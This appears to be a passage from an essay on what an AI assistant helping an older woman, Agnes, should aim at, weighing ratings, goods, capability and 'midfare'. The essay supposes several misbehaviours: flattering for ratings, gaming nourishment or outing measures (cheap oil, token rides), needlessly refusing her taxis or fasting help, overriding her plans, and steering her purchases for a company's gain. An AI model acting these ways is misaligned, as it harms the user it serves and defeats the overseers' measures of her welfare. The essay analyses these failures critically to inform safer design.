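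An assistant optimized for high ratings from Agnes will choose the cakes, because she enjoys them. She gives low marks when it suggests going out in the rain, so it stops suggesting it. When she mentions that she had toast for supper again, it tells her that this sounds cosy. A welfarist could object that ratings are a poor measure of utility, because Agnes may be lonely by the end of the month. The assistant could ask her how she feels then, instead of asking for a rating after every exchange. But if she has grown used to staying in, she may still say that she is content.

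If its target is adequate intake and regular outings, the assistant chooses the cooked meals and the three taxis, which is probably the best of the four weeks. But if she fasts on a Friday, she eats enough on only six days instead of seven, and an assistant that had to raise this number might send a hot lunch to her door or remind her about food every hour until she gave in. Using a weekly average only partly solves this problem. If she needs 1,800 kcal a day, or 12,600 a week, the assistant would serve her 2,100 on each of the other six days, still treating her fast as a shortage to make up.

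If the target is to keep Agnes's options open, the assistant buys ingredients and holds the rest as taxi credit. She can then fast without interference. But she was not fasting this week, and she still ate enough on only four days, perhaps because she did not feel like cooking or because she forgot. The target gives the same result in either case. A careful capability theorist would rightly say that a woman who forgets her meals has lost part of her ability to feed herself, but the assistant can discover this only by finding out what she eats.

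Sen's refined functionings suggest a better rule for the midfare target. The assistant could count a day as satisfactory if Agnes ate enough, or if she had decided to fast and had food in the house. This rule would work only if she told the assistant when she was fasting and it accepted what she said.

### What AI researchers have aimed at

Nobody seems to have proposed midfare by name as a target for an AI system. Researchers came close in an older debate about fairness in machine learning. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) discussed what the "currency of egalitarianism" should be and listed welfare, resources and capabilities, citing a paper by Cohen for welfare. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) argued that researchers who treated unfairness as a matter of allocating resources had inherited the bias against disabled people that capability theorists find in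 Rawls. He proposed capabilities as the alternative.

Developers have mostly trained chatbots on a kind of utility, the satisfaction of preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer, and training then makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. This satisfies only a rater's immediate preference between two texts. As evidence of the effects, Anderson and colleagues note that models endorse questionable views of a situation far more often than people do and that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. A 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed personal advice from an AI system but that their well-being did not improve.

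In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues think a single preference score can be acceptable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They think it does not suit an assistant that helps someone over a long period, because that person's preferences change and may conflict. Such an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, who would not "try to optimize that person's life". Agnes's assistant does both kinds of work, since choosing between two brands of milk is a narrow task, but dividing her money between food and outings affects how she lives.

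Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval. They suggest asking users days or weeks later about regret, progress towards their goals and satisfaction with life. Most of this is utility measured later, but they would also have the system watch for disrupted sleep, which is midfare. They have not tested such a mode.

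Anthropic similarly asks its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. The constitution does not reduce flourishing to a list of measurable states.

Trials with people also tend to measure feelings and beliefs. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a well-being app among students, which used questionnaires about mood, loneliness and belonging. *Bloom* (2025) describes an exercise coach built on a language model. Its users became more satisfied with how active they were and more convinced that exercise was good for them than a control group did, but either change could occur without anyone becoming fitter.

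#### Capability

London and Heidari's model is the most developed capability-based proposal. They write a person's functionings as b = f(x; s, c), where x is her resources, c her own characteristics, s the society she lives in, and f the use she makes of what she has. Her freedom, Q, is her capability set. Its subset Q* contains only the lives in which she reaches a minimum level of every basic capability. They draw on Nussbaum's list of ten for the basic capabilities. An AI system must not leave Q* empty, and for every life that is among the best by the person's own considered values, it must leave her one at least as good.

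Suppose Agnes can live with or without long fasts. Without them she scores 9 for nourishment and 4 for devotion, and with them she scores 6 and 9. If the minimum for nourishment is 7, only the life without fasts is in Q*. But neither life is better in both respects, so both are among her best. An assistant that spent her food money on taxis, so that she could not eat enough, would empty Q*. An assistant that prevented her from fasting would leave Q* unchanged but would still wrong her, because she could no longer reach 9 for devotion.

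The model therefore sets a minimum for what she could have, and London and Heidari accept that some people will choose to live below it. The reason given in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which many capability theorists share, is that judging the quality of a life by functionings alone is misleading. London and Heidari have not tested their model on a working system. They offer it as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and say they do not intend anyone to automate it.

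In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a system on something like capability. They start from empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Formally, it is the most information her choice of action could carry about the resulting state. If she has four actions that reliably lead to four different states, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four lead to the same state, it is zero.

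Ellis and colleagues' assistant helps programmers by completing code. While someone types predictable code, her choices carry little information, so the assistant should write that part and stop when a real decision comes up. For training, they select the longest continuation whose probability, estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.13, so with a threshold of 0.5 the assistant learns to suggest three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

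In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent less of what they had accepted. With a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 per cent over one alternative. These results are encouraging for programming, but the study with people relied on preferences and acceptance, so it measured a capability target partly by utility.

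The same idea could help Agnes. An assistant could reorder her usual milk and bread without asking, and check with her about Friday. But empowerment treats all distinguishable outcomes as equally important. A choice between two brands of biscuit is worth one bit, and so is a choice between eating and going hungry. A baby in a padded suit has almost no empowerment, even if the suit keeps her warm.

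#### Benchmarks and a nutrition trial

Benchmarks of flourishing are standard tests that compare AI models by their behavior, and they do not measure anyone's condition. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores the answers that models give. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a judge reads finished conversations and decides whether the model behaved desirably or harmfully. ImpactBench's review of earlier efforts found that most concentrate on mental and emotional well-being. A benchmark of this kind could show that the assistant gives Agnes sensible advice about protein, but it could not show whether she eats any protein.

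The nearest thing to a test of midfare is a trial of a nutrition chatbot in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025). For seven weeks in 2024, participants recorded their meals every day in an app, talked to the chatbot at least five times a week, and completed a weekly mood questionnaire. The researchers therefore recorded what people ate separately from how they felt. The food record still depended on what participants chose to enter, and what people eat is only a guide to how well nourished they are.

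| Work | Target | Use | Test and figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| London and Heidari | Capability | Floor, and a standard for what counts as help | No test |
| Ellis and colleagues | Capability, as empowerment | Objective | 18 programmers, and simulated programmers |
| Anderson and colleagues | Mostly utility, measured later | Score, then possibly objective | No test |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Utility | Score | Randomised trial, with very small standardised effects on loneliness (−0.03) and belonging (0.04) |
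| *Bloom* | Mostly utility | Score | Belief in the benefits of exercise rose by 1.2 points and satisfaction with activity by 0.6, without tests of significance |
| *When LLMs Can't Help* | Food eaten, and utility | Score | Randomised trial in which 81 of 87 people finished |

### Why flattery works less well on midfare

Midfare has one clear advantage over approval as a target. If Agnes says that tea and toast are plenty and the assistant agrees, she may give it a higher rating, but she gets no more protein. To improve her nourishment, the assistant has to help her eat better.

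The advantage extends to slower kinds of influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system built to satisfy preferences can succeed either by respecting people or by changing what they want, and that we can't tell which has happened from the fact that their preferences are satisfied. If months of comfortable conversation taught Agnes to prefer staying home to seeing her friends, her ratings would rise, but she would go out less, and a score that counted her outings would fall.

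An assistant that people listen to could greatly improve or worsen their midfare. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites Luettgau and colleagues' finding that people report following AI advice about health, careers and relationships after conversations of only 20 minutes. It also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, so people do not accept all the advice they are given.

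With a midfare target, flattery works less well only if someone checks Agnes's condition without relying on her word. If the measure is her own account of what she ate, an assistant could raise its score by making her reluctant to admit that she skipped lunch. Readings from her bathroom scales and a record of her phone's location would be more reliable, but both are more intrusive than a rating out of five. Permission therefore matters more for a midfare target than for one based on ratings, or on goods, which can be measured from receipts.

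### Gaming the indicator

The assistant can game any measure of nourishment. If it has to deliver 12,600 kcal a week, it can supply most of them with a litre of cheap sunflower oil, which contains about 8,000. If it has to raise Agnes's weight, salty food may work for a while by making her body hold more water. If it has to book three outings, three rides to the end of the road will meet the target. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the measured number.

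One response is to define the states more carefully. The system could count protein and vegetables as well as energy, for example, and count an outing only if Agnes confirms that she went where she wanted. This helps, but every new definition has its own gaps.

Keeping some checks out of the objective is more effective. A nurse could visit every three months to test Agnes's grip and watch her get up from a chair. The results remain good evidence of how she is as long as nobody trains or instructs the assistant to improve them, because it then gains nothing by distorting them.

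A floor also gives the assistant less reason to game the measure than an objective does. Once Agnes eats enough, the assistant gets no credit for a further litre of oil. Below the floor it still has a reason to game the measure, so the nurse is still useful. The other targets are no harder to game. An assistant can increase goods by filling a larder with cheap rice, raise ratings by flattery, and add options by offering forty kinds of biscuit.

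### Refusals

A system that aims at people's physical condition may override what they want. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) asks whether a self-driving car programmed to prevent harm would let its owner drive to a party. An assistant that had to protect Agnes from falls could decline to book her a taxi on every icy day in January.

Fixed rules can have a similar effect. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) has a model edit advice on well-being and instructs it never to recommend "skipping meals", smoking or changes of medication. The rule is sensible for strangers, some of whom may have eating disorders, but an assistant that followed it might be unable to help Agnes plan a fast safely. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) considers a user who asks for advice about vapes, and concludes that an agent with a duty to act in her interests should guide her but leave the decision to her.

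London and Heidari give four conditions under which overriding a competent adult is justified. The intervener must know what the person would choose based on her own considered values. The person must be unaware of a fact that would change her choice. It must be impossible to tell her in time. And the intervention must not burden her more than the risk warrants.

Suppose Agnes's doctor prescribes gliclazide, a diabetes drug that can lower blood sugar dangerously in someone who is not eating. She plans to fast on Friday and does not know about the risk. The assistant may be sure she would want to know, but since it can tell her, it has no justification for cancelling her plans or hiding the calendar entry. It should warn her in plain words and suggest she ring the doctor. If she collapses, nobody can inform her, so it should call an ambulance.

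Agnes can also give permission in advance. London and Heidari's example is someone who, before going out drinking, installs software to stop himself sending messages he would regret. Agnes might tell the assistant to ring her daughter if she has not eaten for two days and has not said that she is fasting, or if she loses 3 kg in six months. That is 5 per cent of her 60 kg, and doctors often investigate an unintended loss of that size over six months to a year. The second instruction is for the case where she says she is fasting but has really lost her appetite.

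Under this arrangement, the floor requires the assistant to tell someone but does not require Agnes to eat. She must also be able to change her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that making the final choice does not by itself give people control over what an assistant does, and examines whether they can revise an earlier direction. If Agnes asked in January for reminders about lunch and finds them unbearable in March, she should be able to end them with one sentence.

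The arrangement works less well if Agnes develops dementia. She might cancel the call to her daughter because she is confused. London and Heidari's model covers only adults who are competent to decide, so someone who knew her would have to judge what she would have wanted. Choosing a different target for the assistant would not remove the need for that judgement.

### Music, friends and a trip to Lisbon

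Nourishment and outings are a small part of a good life. Agnes might want to save £25 a week to visit her brother in Lisbon. An assistant that maximised adequate meals and outings would spend £86 of her £90, and with only £4 left she might never save enough to see him.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems should aim to help people flourish, which is more ambitious than preventing harm. Its view of flourishing combines several theories of well-being instead of choosing one. A midfare target looks meagre compared with this aim.

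The objection is strong if midfare is the assistant's only objective, but much weaker if basic midfare is a floor. A floor of enough food and one outing a week costs £62, which leaves Agnes £28 to spend as she likes or save for Lisbon. Cohen thought the ranking of higher midfare states depends on what people enjoy or want, so the assistant has to learn from Agnes how much the trip matters to her. If the assistant also had a target for flourishing, somebody else would have decided how much family, music and religion should count in her life.

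Even with a floor, some questions about weights remain. If a heating bill cut her budget to £55, she could not have both the food and the outing. No measure of midfare can settle which she should give up, so the assistant should ask her, and also tell her that help may be available.

### Depending on the company

Agnes's meals and outings would depend on a company that could raise its prices, change the model or close the service. Pettit raises the same worry about a generous ruler, whose subjects can be well fed and still have reason to object to one person's power over their food. London and Heidari observe that once someone relies on an AI system for something critical, its faults become dangerous to her, even if the task looked trivial before.

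The company also has its own interests. It might earn a commission from one supermarket, or earn more the longer Agnes talks to the assistant. London and Heidari call it exploitation to steer a person towards what benefits oneself or a third party without regard to that person's plans. A supermarket that paid the company to send Agnes there could charge her 20 per cent more than usual for adequate food, and the overcharge would not show up in her weight or in how often she goes out.

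Neither midfare nor the other targets protect against this, so the remedies have to come from law and contract. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* proposes that conversational agents should owe their users a fiduciary duty, as a trustee or a doctor does. Under that duty, the company could still try to keep Agnes engaged, but only as far as this served her interests. Anderson and colleagues add that companies should disclose what each mode aims at, so that outsiders can check whether it behaves as claimed.

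Agnes also needs to be able to manage without the assistant. She could keep the grocer's telephone number and do one shop a month herself, with a taxi there and back, so that she remembers how. A week's worth of tins that she can open would feed her if the service stopped, which is one good reason to care about the larder.
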